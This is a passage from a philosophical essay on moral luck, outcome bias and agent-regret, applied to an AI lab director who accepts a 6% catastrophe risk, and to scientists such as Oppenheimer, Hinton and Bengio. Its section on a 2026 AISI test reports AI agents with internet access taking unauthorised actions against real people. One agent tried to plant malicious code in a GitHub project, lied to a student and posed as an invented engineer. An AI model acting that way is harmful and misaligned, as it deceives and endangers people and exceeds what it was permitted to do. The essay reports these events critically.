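On this view, the result changes what we should believe about a decision but not how bad the decision was. If we knew that both directors had taken a 6% risk for the same reasons, we would learn nothing more about their decisions from the result and have no reason to blame one more than the other. In practice, we would know only that each had estimated the risk at 6%. A catastrophe would be a reason to check whether the unlucky director's estimate was too low, and to check the other director's estimate too if they had used the same methods.

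The law often treats results as important. In the United States, murder generally carries a heavier sentence than attempted murder, even if the victim survived only because he tripped as the gun went off. H. L. A. Hart asked why an accident of this kind should reduce the punishment of someone just as dangerous and wicked. The Model Penal Code recommends punishing at least some attempts as severely as the completed crimes. David Lewis explored a defence of the usual practice in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). On this defence, the law in effect runs a lottery among people who try to kill, and it treats them equally if each has the same chance of a heavy sentence.

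### The case for real moral luck

Other philosophers keep the third claim and give up the first. Michael Moore points out that we resent people more when they succeed in doing harm, and feel guiltier when we have done harm ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more to blame. One could add that the unlucky driver did something worse, because he ran over a child. Wolf (2001) replies in *The Moral of Moral Luck* that this assumes what it is meant to prove, since the drivers' acts differ only because of an event neither of them controlled.

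Michael Otsuka defends a more limited kind of moral luck. He thinks that a person is to blame only if she could have avoided all blame, but that a bad result can increase her blame once she takes a risk she shouldn't take. A careful driver who hits a dog is not to blame, while a reckless driver who hits one is more to blame than a reckless driver who doesn't. On his view, the catastrophe makes the unlucky director guiltier than the lucky one if she wasn't justified in building, but it can't make her blameworthy if she was, however many people die.

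The hardest objection to equal blame concerns other kinds of luck. Nagel observed that we don't control our characters or circumstances any more than we control results. If we refuse to blame people for anything that depends on luck, we will end up blaming nobody for anything. He thought the problem had no solution. Robert Hartman (2017) instead concludes that all these kinds of luck can affect how much someone is to blame. He imagines three women with identical plans to commit murder. One sneezes and can't pull the trigger, one fires but hits a passing bird, and one kills her victim. Hartman thinks the woman who sneezes is less to blame than the woman who hits the bird, purely because of her circumstances. He argues that if luck can affect blame in that case, it can also make the killer more to blame than the woman who hits the bird.

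One can deny that the woman who sneezes is less to blame, since she was just as determined to kill. Zimmerman goes much further and holds that someone who would freely have committed a crime in other circumstances is as much to blame as the person who committed it, even though there is nothing in particular she is to blame for. On his view, a schoolteacher who would have built the dangerous system if she had been running the laboratory is as much to blame as the director who did.

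That is hard to believe, and we can reasonably stop before we reach it. The lucky director decided to put other people's lives at risk, and they can complain about that decision whether or not they were harmed. Nobody has a similar complaint against the schoolteacher, who has never put anyone in danger. If blame responds to how someone has chosen to treat other people, it can depend on which choices she happened to face without depending on how they turned out.

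According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams thought that morality appeals to people partly because it offers "solace to a sense of the world's unfairness", since anyone can be a good person, even without luck in wealth or talent. But he added that this is little comfort unless moral worth is also the most important kind of worth. Although he had coined the term "moral luck", he accepted in 1993 that morality in this sense has no room for luck. He argued instead that luck matters to the wider question of how to live. His example was an artist whose decision to leave his family is justified, if at all, only by his later success. If a laboratory director claimed that success justified her in the same way, the people she endangered would have no reason to agree.

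### Accepting more than one's share

Wolf accepts that the two drivers are equally to blame, but she finds it eerie to suppose that they should feel the same. She imagines the driver who killed the child having nightmares, being unable to drive for weeks and wanting to do something for the family. The other driver reads about the accident in the newspaper, immediately makes an appointment to have his brakes fixed and never neglects them again. Otherwise he carries on as before. If they should blame themselves equally, at least one is reacting wrongly. But we would be appalled if the first man reacted like the second, and we would worry about the second man's mental health if he reacted like the first. Wolf doesn't think a reaction in between would suit either man.

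She also notes that the unlucky driver's friends would rightly tell him that he was only a little careless and very unlucky, but they would be disturbed if he had already thought of this himself and needed no consoling. She thinks this is because a decent person takes responsibility for the results of his actions beyond what he is strictly to blame for. She calls this a virtue without a name and compares it to generosity, because it gives more than justice requires.

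Moore objects that if the unlucky driver ought to blame himself more, there is no good reason to deny that he is more to blame. Darren Domsky complains that Wolf describes only part of what people think, since they also judge the unlucky driver to be guiltier. Wolf can answer Moore with her own comparison to a guest who breaks a vase through no fault of her own. The guest may rightly insist on paying for it without being mistaken about whose fault it was, and her host may rightly say that she needn't.

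Wolf's view works better for the unlucky director than for the lucky one. The lucky driver learned from the other man's accident, but if there has been no catastrophe anywhere, the lucky director has no such example to learn from. She is likely to conclude that her judgement was sound and to take a similar risk with her next system. If her decision was unjustified, someone has to tell her so.

One reason to blame lucky risk-takers less is that there are so many of them. Henning Jensen argued in 1984 that if we blamed everyone who took a careless risk as severely as those who cause harm, we would be demanding more care than people can manage. That is a sensible reason not to shame every driver with an overdue inspection. It doesn't justify blaming the lucky director less, because very few people are in a position to risk a catastrophe, and they can reasonably be expected to meet a very high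 standard.

### How knowing the result affects judgement

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies that tested whether a decision's result influences how people judge it. Students assessed medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with chest pain, although 8% of patients die from the operation. The man survived in one version and died in another. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had, so the result gave them no reason to think he had overlooked something. They still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well, and they rated the person who made it as more competent or were more willing to let that person decide for them.

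The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, who each rated both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it online with 692 people, each shown only one result, and again found that decisions seemed better when they had succeeded. In 2014 work by Heather Lench and colleagues, described in Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments*, 90% of people rejected moral luck as a principle, but results clearly affected how they judged particular cases.

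A related error is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave two groups of participants the same evidence about a city's flood risk. Among those asked in advance whether the city needed to pay for a precaution, 24% thought it did. Among those told that a flood had occurred, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution.

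Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, tested whether people hold the third claim in the puzzle. When participants compared, side by side, a lucky and an unlucky person who had behaved identically, the vast majority judged them equally blameworthy and their acts equally wrong. When each participant read about only one of them, the unlucky person received more blame. Participants who read only about the unlucky person also judged her more negligent, which accounted for nearly all of the extra blame. The outcome affected judgements about punishment more than judgements about blame.

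These findings support Richards, since participants seem to have inferred the carelessness from the harm. They don't settle who deserves blame, because most people could be wrong about that. A defender of moral luck could also give less weight to what people say in a calm comparison than to how they respond to someone who has actually killed a child. But the experiments give us reason to distrust that response. If people usually blame an unlucky person more because they have misjudged how careless she was, their reaction is poor evidence that she deserves more blame.

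After a catastrophe, everyone will know only the unlucky director's case, and many will be angry and grieving. An inquiry could reduce the bias by asking some experts to assess her decision from the documents she had at the time, without telling them what happened. After a famous disaster, it might be impossible to find experts who don't already know the outcome, but the inquiry could at least compare her conduct with that of laboratories that took similar risks and had no accident.

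### The maintainer who refused

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came close to causing serious harm in July 2026 while measuring how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as was common in such tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

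In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into myNetwork, a free program on GitHub. It invented several people and used them to press the program's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* identifies the person who warned that the code was malicious as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his CV after more than 20 companies had turned him down for internships. The agent told him the code was harmless, then posed as a German engineer called Lena Brandt who agreed with it. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He checked with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the code.

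AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached anyone who installed the program, and AISI might have been responsible for damage to their computers. Because he refused, there is no such damage, and in Zimmerman's terms AISI is responsible for fewer things. It is still responsible for the lies its agent told to Demir and others.

AISI had decided to run the test in that way before anyone on GitHub saw the code, so what happened afterwards didn't make the decision any better. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and hadn't told them not to deceive people. The agents' actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On 21 July OpenAI had announced that its own agents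 had attacked Hugging Face during a test, which was a strong reason to reconsider any test that gave capable agents a route to the internet. Four days gave AISI little time to change its procedures, but enough to suspend the test.

AISI deserves credit for precautions that worked. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. It could also reasonably expect maintainers to check code from strangers, as they commonly do. But it hadn't asked this maintainer to protect the public from its experiment, and nobody could have planned for a student who happened to need something for his CV. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Other people deserve the credit for the good result to the extent that it came from their alertness.

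AISI therefore seems to be as much at fault as it would have been if the maintainer had been tired that day and approved the code. How serious that fault was depends on what its staff knew and how valuable the test was, and it may well have been modest. If the code had spread, many people would probably have called the same decisions reckless. AISI now knows what such agents may do, and it has promised monitoring and tighter limits on internet access during tests. If it ran the same test again without them, it would have much less of an excuse, even if another maintainer rejected the code.

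### If nobody is left to judge

The disagreement about moral luck matters in practice when the possible result is human extinction. Suppose we wait to see how such a risk turns out before blaming the director who took it. We would never blame her, because either there would be no disaster or nobody would be left to blame her. A director who cared only about her reputation or freedom would therefore have nothing to fear from either result. Lewis's lottery also fails here, because nobody would be alive to carry out the heavy sentence.

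If the catastrophe is extinction, people also can't learn from the result in the way Richards describes. In the example of careful and reckless developers, only a catastrophe revealed much about which kind a developer was. Anyone alive to look back will see only launches that went well, including those of the reckless developers.

People who believe in moral luck can accept most of this. They think a bad result adds to the blame for a reckless decision, but they can still blame the decision before any result, just as police arrest drunk drivers who haven't hit anyone. After extinction, nobody would be left to assign the additional blame, so in practice their position is the same as Zimmerman's.

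Judging a director before the outcome is known would keep people from mistaking bad luck for carelessness, or excusing recklessness because the result was good. She would have to defend her 6% before the launch, to people who don't work for her and still have the power to stop it.

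## Regret over a risk one foresaw

Suppose the director defends her 6% figure before the launch, independent experts agree that building is the safer choice, and the catastrophe happens anyway. The survivors have no good grounds to blame her. But it would be disturbing if she read the death toll as calmly as she might read about an earthquake in another country, because she helped cause these deaths and had known that she might.

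### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams's best-known example of harm without fault, from his essay on moral luck (reproduced by Information Philosopher), is a lorry driver who runs over a child. In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, Sussman (2014) calls the driver Larry and adds that he was sober and attentive, drove at a safe speed and had maintained his vehicle. Unlike the driver who put off having his brakes checked, Larry had taken all reasonable care.

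Anyone who hears about the accident can regret it, in the ordinary sense of thinking that things would have been much better otherwise and wishing they had been. This kind of regret doesn't require any connection with the event. People regret that a summer was too hot, and Sussman mentions regretting that his children can't both become independent adults and stay small.

Larry's feeling differs even from that of a passenger in his cab. Williams called Larry's feeling agent-regret, and held that people can feel it only about their own actions or actions they took part in. Larry keeps thinking about what he did and what he might have done instead. He also wants to do something for the parents himself, and a payment from an insurance fund wouldn't satisfy that wish.

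Remorse goes further, because a person who feels it believes they did wrong, owe an apology and amends, and may rightly be blamed by others. Guilt is very similar, but Sussman thinks remorse is mainly about the wrongful act, while guilt is mainly about the wrongdoer and what he deserves. That is why we accuse people of wallowing in guilt but not in remorse. If Larry had been drunk, he ought to feel remorse. If he spent the following year thinking mainly about what a terrible person he was, he would be feeling guilt, which is less likely to help the parents.

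### Is agent-regret a mistake?

Agent-regret is puzzling because Larry seems to reproach himself for something he knows wasn't his fault. Pendergraft observes that the feeling seems appropriate, yet we try to talk people out of it, as the friends of Wolf's unlucky driver do.

Perhaps Larry mistakes the regret everyone feels over the child's death for remorse that he has no reason to feel. *Agent-Regret and Regret Consequentialism* distinguishes two senses of "mistake": deciding badly on the information one had or should have had, and making a decision that turns out badly. Daniel Jacobson, whose view the paper discusses, thinks agent-regret is about bad decisions. If so, Larry's feeling doesn't fit the facts, because he didn't decide badly.

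A confused feeling can still reflect well on someone. A father may lie awake while his daughter is on a safe school trip, and we might think less of him if he never worried. Sussman thinks that people who tie self-reproach strictly to fault can similarly say that Larry's feeling is irrational, but that someone incapable of it would be too cold.

Williams thought Larry's regret was rational as well as decent. He held that only "an insane concept of rationality" would rule out such feelings, because nobody can detach themselves from the unintended side of what they do and keep their identity as an agent. Sussman finds "insane" too strong but agrees that agent-regret is rational, because luck inevitably creates antagonism between people. The parents, for instance, might be unable to bear the sight of Larry even though they know he did nothing wrong, and he can respond to their hostility without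 treating it as an error. Jordan MacKenzie argues in *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* that agent-regret belongs to a social practice for coping with bad luck. On this view, we can ask whether Larry's regret makes sense within that practice but not whether it is rational in itself, much as we can't ask whether a chess move is legal apart from the rules of chess.

Larry doesn't seem confused as long as he believes nothing false. He did kill the child, and he can be horrified by this without thinking he did wrong. If he starts to think he did wrong, his friends should correct him.

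### Losing a gamble one was right to take

Larry accepted only the tiny danger that comes with any drive, whereas the director judged the danger to be large and went ahead. She is more like a surgeon whose patient has a 7.6% chance of dying without an operation and a 6% chance of dying from it. The surgeon recommends the operation, and the patient agrees and dies.

The surgeon can, without contradiction, wish she hadn't operated, given what she knows now, and think she was right to operate, given what she knew then. She should recommend the operation to the next patient with the same disease, and she should also speak to this patient's family. If a colleague told her not to feel bad because the odds had favoured operating, he would be defending a decision she hadn't doubted.

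The director can have the same two thoughts, except that the people she endangered had not agreed to the risk. Williams suggested that agent-regret may be stronger when a person's agency is fuller than in a road accident. Her agency was much fuller than Larry's, because she had chosen to build the system that caused the deaths and had put a number on the danger.

This assumes she was right to build. If no independent reviewer had checked her figures, remorse is the right response, whether or not a catastrophe followed.

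### What a right choice can leave behind

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams pointed out that conflicting obligations differ from conflicting beliefs. If you think your train leaves at nine and then learn it leaves at ten, you drop the first belief. If you miss lunch with a friend because you stopped to help at a car crash, you did the right thing but still owe your friend an explanation. Philosophers call this kind of obligation a moral remainder.

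Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes outweighing a reason from cancelling it. Your friend could have cancelled your promise by releasing you from it, but the crash only outweighed it. Fives (2026), in *Regret for the Defeated Directive*, similarly argues that it is rational to regret not acting on a reason that still binds you, even if a weightier reason defeated it.

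Williams complained that traditional moral theories can't account for this regret, because on those theories a right choice can't involve a moral loss. Sussman replies that they can. A doctor who rightly leaves one patient to treat several others has done no wrong, but she may still owe the first patient an explanation, and she should listen to his anger without rushing to defend herself.

Ruth Barcan Marcus went further in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). Someone who can save only one of two identical twins has an equally strong obligation to each, and Marcus thought it would be appropriate to feel guilty about the twin who died. She valued this guilt because it motivates people to arrange their lives and institutions to avoid such choices. One can object that nobody could have saved both twins, and that dread of facing another such choice would be motive enough. But Marcus's advice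 applies to the director whatever we call the feeling, because she had helped create the race that limited her options, even if building was the least dangerous one left.

Michael Walzer's 1973 article on dirty hands describes a politician whose forces have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings. The politician believes torture is wrong, but he orders it to save the residents. Walzer thought the politician was right to give the order, but had still done wrong and ought to feel guilty. We can tell from his guilt that he doesn't break moral rules lightly. Kai Nielsen replied that a politician who chooses the lesser evil does nothing wrong, so he may feel anguish but is not guilty.

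Walzer also worried that this guilt might have no consequences for the politician, because there is usually nobody to punish him for what he did. An AI executive who describes her sleepless nights and then launches the system on schedule raises the same worry.

The director's hands are dirty in a somewhat different way. The politician deliberately hurts a particular man to save others, while the director hopes that nobody will be hurt. But she does override people's claim to a say in a risk to their own lives. That claim remains if her system runs safely, so she owes the public an explanation even if she chose rightly and nobody is hurt.

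### Apology, candour and repair

If people must answer for harm they caused without fault, as Kiener argues, they need to know how to do it. Medicine has a fairly detailed procedure. Since 2014, NHS hospitals in England have had a legal duty of candour. When an unexpected incident seriously harms a patient, the hospital must tell the patient or family, explain what it knows and apologise, whether or not anyone was at fault. The regulation defines an apology as an expression of sorrow or regret, and under a 2006 law an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence.

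Admitting errors may not lead to more lawsuits, although lawyers sometimes warn that it will. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s. New claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, though other changes may have contributed.

"Sorry" can express either sorrow or an admission of fault, so a careless company can sound remorseful while admitting nothing. A blameless person who confesses to a fault can also do harm, because investigators may stop looking for the real cause. The director should therefore state exactly what she did. She built the system, put the chance of catastrophe at 6%, believed the alternative was worse and did not ask the public. Calling the result a tragic accident would leave out most of this.

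In *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, Jake Wojtowicz looks to tort law and restorative justice for better ways to respond to people who do harm without fault. Restorative justice often brings together the person who did the harm and those who suffered it. A meeting might help both Larry and the parents, if the parents want one. After a catastrophe, the nearest equivalent for the director would be public testimony, and the survivors would have no duty to console her. Insurers and governments could pay far more compensation than she could, but only she and her colleagues would know in detail how they built the system, and sharing that knowledge might prevent more deaths.

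### Gauguin's gamble

Williams described a painter he called Gauguin, though he didn't claim to follow the historical facts. This Gauguin cares about the people who depend on him, but he leaves them in order to paint. He can't know beforehand whether he has the talent, and Williams thought only success could justify his choice.

Williams thought it mattered how such a gamble fails. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops Gauguin from ever painting again, his family has suffered for nothing, but he will never learn whether he was wrong. If he settles in Tahiti and paints badly, he was wrong. Williams called the injury bad luck extrinsic to the project, and the lack of talent bad luck intrinsic to it.

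Williams didn't think Gauguin could use any rule to determine in advance whether he was justified in leaving his family. A rule that permitted great artists to leave would be useless to a man who doesn't yet know whether he is one, and a rule that permitted anyone convinced of his own greatness to leave would excuse the deluded. Williams also thought it absurd to require that the conviction be reasonable, since Gauguin could hardly check it by consulting professors of art.

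A painter whose early work impresses people with nothing to gain from praising it has better evidence of his talent than one who has never finished a canvas, so his choice to leave his family and paint is more reasonable, whether or not he succeeds. Thomas Nagel also objected that if success changes how Gauguin feels about his life but gives him no defence against the people he left, this shows only that Gauguin's deepest feelings need not be moral ones. Bernard Williams had already conceded part of this, since he said that even a successful Gauguin may be unable to justify himself to those who suffered. We can also be glad that the paintings exist without thinking that he was right to leave.

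The director's defence is about odds, and a single catastrophe doesn't prove that the chance was higher than 6%. But people who start AI laboratories often also bet that they will be the careful ones. If a catastrophe happens because the director's staff skipped their checks, she has lost that bet, just as Gauguin loses his by painting badly. If it happens because an earthquake damages the building, her bad luck is more like his injury. Outsiders could inspect her laboratory before the launch, so she has less excuse than Gauguin for waiting to see how things turn out.

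### Being glad of a bad decision

A successful Gauguin may find that he can't regret leaving, because everything he now values depends on it. R. Jay Wallace discussed this problem in *The View from Here* (2013). Holroyd explains in *On regretting things I didn't do and couldn't have done* that, for Wallace, regret looks back but resembles an intention because it is connected to what we go on valuing. A standard example is a girl who has a baby at 14. She may later agree that it would have been wiser to wait, but she loves her son, who would not exist if she had waited. Wallace thinks that people who fully affirm what gives their lives meaning must also affirm whatever was necessary for it, and so can't regret it all things considered.

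Sussman disagrees and thinks a person could be glad to be alive and still regret that their family had to flee Russia, even if they would never have been born otherwise. They would be wishing for the good without the bad, and people can wish for that even when it is impossible. Wallace might reply that such a wish falls short of regretting the event itself. On either view, people can still see what was wrong with a past event even if they cannot wish that it had not happened.

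An AI researcher who owes her career, her closest friends and her marriage to the field may understandably be unable to wish that nobody had ever developed AI. But her attachment wouldn't be evidence either way about whether the research was worth the risk.

Elizabeth Harman criticised a related way of reasoning in a 2009 article. The 14-year-old might argue that if she has a baby now, she will love him and be glad that she had him, so she should have him now. Harman accepted that the girl's prediction may be true and that her later gladness would be reasonable, but denied that the conclusion follows. The gladness would come from her love for that particular child, and if she waited, she would love a later child just as much. Similarly, parents who could cure their baby's deafness may predict that they will love a deaf son as he is and be glad that they didn't change him, but that prediction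 is no reason to refuse the cure.

People could defend a risky launch by saying that our grandchildren will be glad we built AI. They may well be glad, because they will have grown up with AI and their lives will depend on it. But if we had waited, they would probably have been glad of that too. Even after a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, people born later might be unable to wish that history had gone differently, because they would not otherwise have existed.

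### Regret as a guide to action

Expecting to regret abandoning a good plan can help people keep to it. Suppose a pianist decides not to drink before tonight's concert. At dinner she wants a glass of wine, but she expects to be sorry tomorrow if she has one and glad if she doesn't. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, builds on Michael Bratman's view that a plan is stable when the person expects to look back on it without fair regret. A laboratory that has promised to stop training if its model fails a test could use the same method. If the model fails, everyone may want to continue, so they could ask how they will judge that decision a year later.

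Anticipating regret is a useful guide to a decision only if the later judgement is likely to be sound and people survive to make it. The parents who refused a vaccine to avoid feeling responsible were also anticipating regret, and they put their children in more danger as a result.

Decision theorists have a rule based on regret, called minimax regret, which comes from work by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Here "regret" means the difference between the cost of what you did and the cost of the best thing you could have done, given how the world turned out. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a company must decide whether to release a system that may be dangerous:

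| | Cost if dangerous | Cost if safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Hold back | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The best option in either case causes no loss, so the regret for each option equals its loss. Going ahead could lead to a regret of 100 and holding back to a regret of at most 10, so the company should hold back.

The rule gives this answer however unlikely the danger is, whereas a comparison of expected costs depends on the probability. With a probability p that the system is dangerous, going ahead has an expected cost of 100p and holding back has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). Holding back is better only if

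100p > 10(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 1/11, or about 9%. At 6%, going ahead has an expected cost of 6 and holding back has one of 9.4, so the company should go ahead. Minimax regret would tell it to hold back even if the chance of danger were one in a million.

That is an obvious objection to the rule, since we usually know something about probabilities. Someone who applied it to shopping might never cross a road to buy milk. Another objection is that adding an option that nobody should choose can reverse the result. Suppose the company could also release the system with no safeguards at all, which would bring a benefit of 200 if the system is safe and cost 500 if it is dangerous. The regrets are now as follows:

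| | Regret if dangerous | Regret if safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Hold back | 0 | 210 | 210 |
| Release without safeguards | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The rule now recommends going ahead with safeguards rather than the new option. But neither going ahead nor holding back has changed, so it is hard to see why the company should change its mind.

Minimax regret helps the director no more than avoiding the worst outcome did, because either choice could lead to a catastrophe that the other would have prevented. Defenders of the rule can say that it is meant for people who have no idea of the probabilities, and her 6% may be little better than a guess, but she would face the same problem without any estimate.

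In 1982 Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed theories in which people consider both the regret they might feel and its probability. These theories explain some choices that ordinary expected value doesn't, but they allow a person to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They also treat regret as unpleasant for the person who chooses, and that unpleasantness matters less when the danger falls on other people.

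### What three scientists have said

In October 1945 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman was annoyed, since he regarded the decision to use the bomb as his own. In a 1947 lecture Oppenheimer said that "the physicists have known sin". He later explained that he had meant the sin of pride, of thinking they knew what was good for people. In Tokyo in 1960 he told reporters that he didn't regret his part in the bomb's technical success, but added, "It isn't that I don't feel bad."

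If Oppenheimer thought that building the bomb was right and still felt he had blood on his hands, his feeling was either agent-regret or the guilt of Walzer's politician. But in June 1945 he and three other scientists also advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly against a military target, and that advice needs a separate defense from the technical work.

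Geoffrey Hinton gave an interview to the BBC programme *Newsnight* in January 2026. The Indian Express' *They will wipe us out* said in its headline that he "now regrets his life's work", but reported further down that he did not regret his role. NDTV's *Makes Me Very Sad* also said that he regretted the technology. Both quote him expressing sadness. Hinton said it made him "very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff" when it had become extremely dangerous and people weren't taking the dangers seriously enough. Stellar Moments' *We Created Beings More Intelligent Than Us, and We're Not Ready* (2026), a summary of the interview, reports that he would not undo his work and would make the same decisions again with the same knowledge.

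The headlines are right only if "regret" has its ordinary sense, in which anyone can regret anything. Many readers will have taken it to mean remorse, which Hinton had denied a few weeks earlier. Interviewed by Zhao (2025) for *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he distinguished "two kinds of regret". He said he did not have the guilty kind, which people feel when they knew at the time that they were doing wrong, because he had expected AI to be mainly good and hadn't been very aware of the risks. But he did regret "a bit" that AI was arriving faster than expected, perhaps too fast for people to learn how to live with it.

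Hinton's division leaves out people who didn't know they were doing wrong but should have. He is probably right that he would do the same again with the same knowledge, but that leaves open whether he should have known more. He may have a good answer, since neural networks worked poorly for most of his career and few people then expected them to become dangerous so soon.

He also told Zhao that without him AI might have arrived a week or two later, which is a version of the excuse he gave in 2023. If that is true, he has less reason to think he changed history, but it is less relevant to agent-regret. Suppose a second lorry close behind Larry's would have hit the child anyway. Larry would still have killed the child, and few people would expect him to feel like a bystander.

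By November 2026 Hinton sounded more pessimistic. *We would have been better off never developing it*, in Tom's Guide, reports that he told The Guardian that humanity might have been better off never developing AI. He expressed regret about what people did together, without singling out his own part. *Poate că ne-ar fi fost mai bine fără IA*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, reports that in a new documentary he speaks of a duty to use his reputation to warn people. He bases this duty on his influence rather than on what he did, so it isn't clearly an attempt to make amends.

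Yoshua Bengio came closest to admitting a mistake. CBS News asked him in November 2026, for *We're racing towards huge dangers*, how he felt about his past work. He said it had been exciting and he had learned a lot, but that he "should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier". He thought he had focused on the good side of his work and too little on its possible consequences. He was criticising his own thinking at the time, which Hinton does not do in his statements. His remorse was mild, and he described the failing as one he shares with most people.

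Bengio has also changed his research, and now works on making AI safe at LawZero, a non-profit. He says that since the attack on Hugging Face, LawZero has turned to projects that could have an effect sooner. Unlike Larry, he can still try to prevent the harm he fears.
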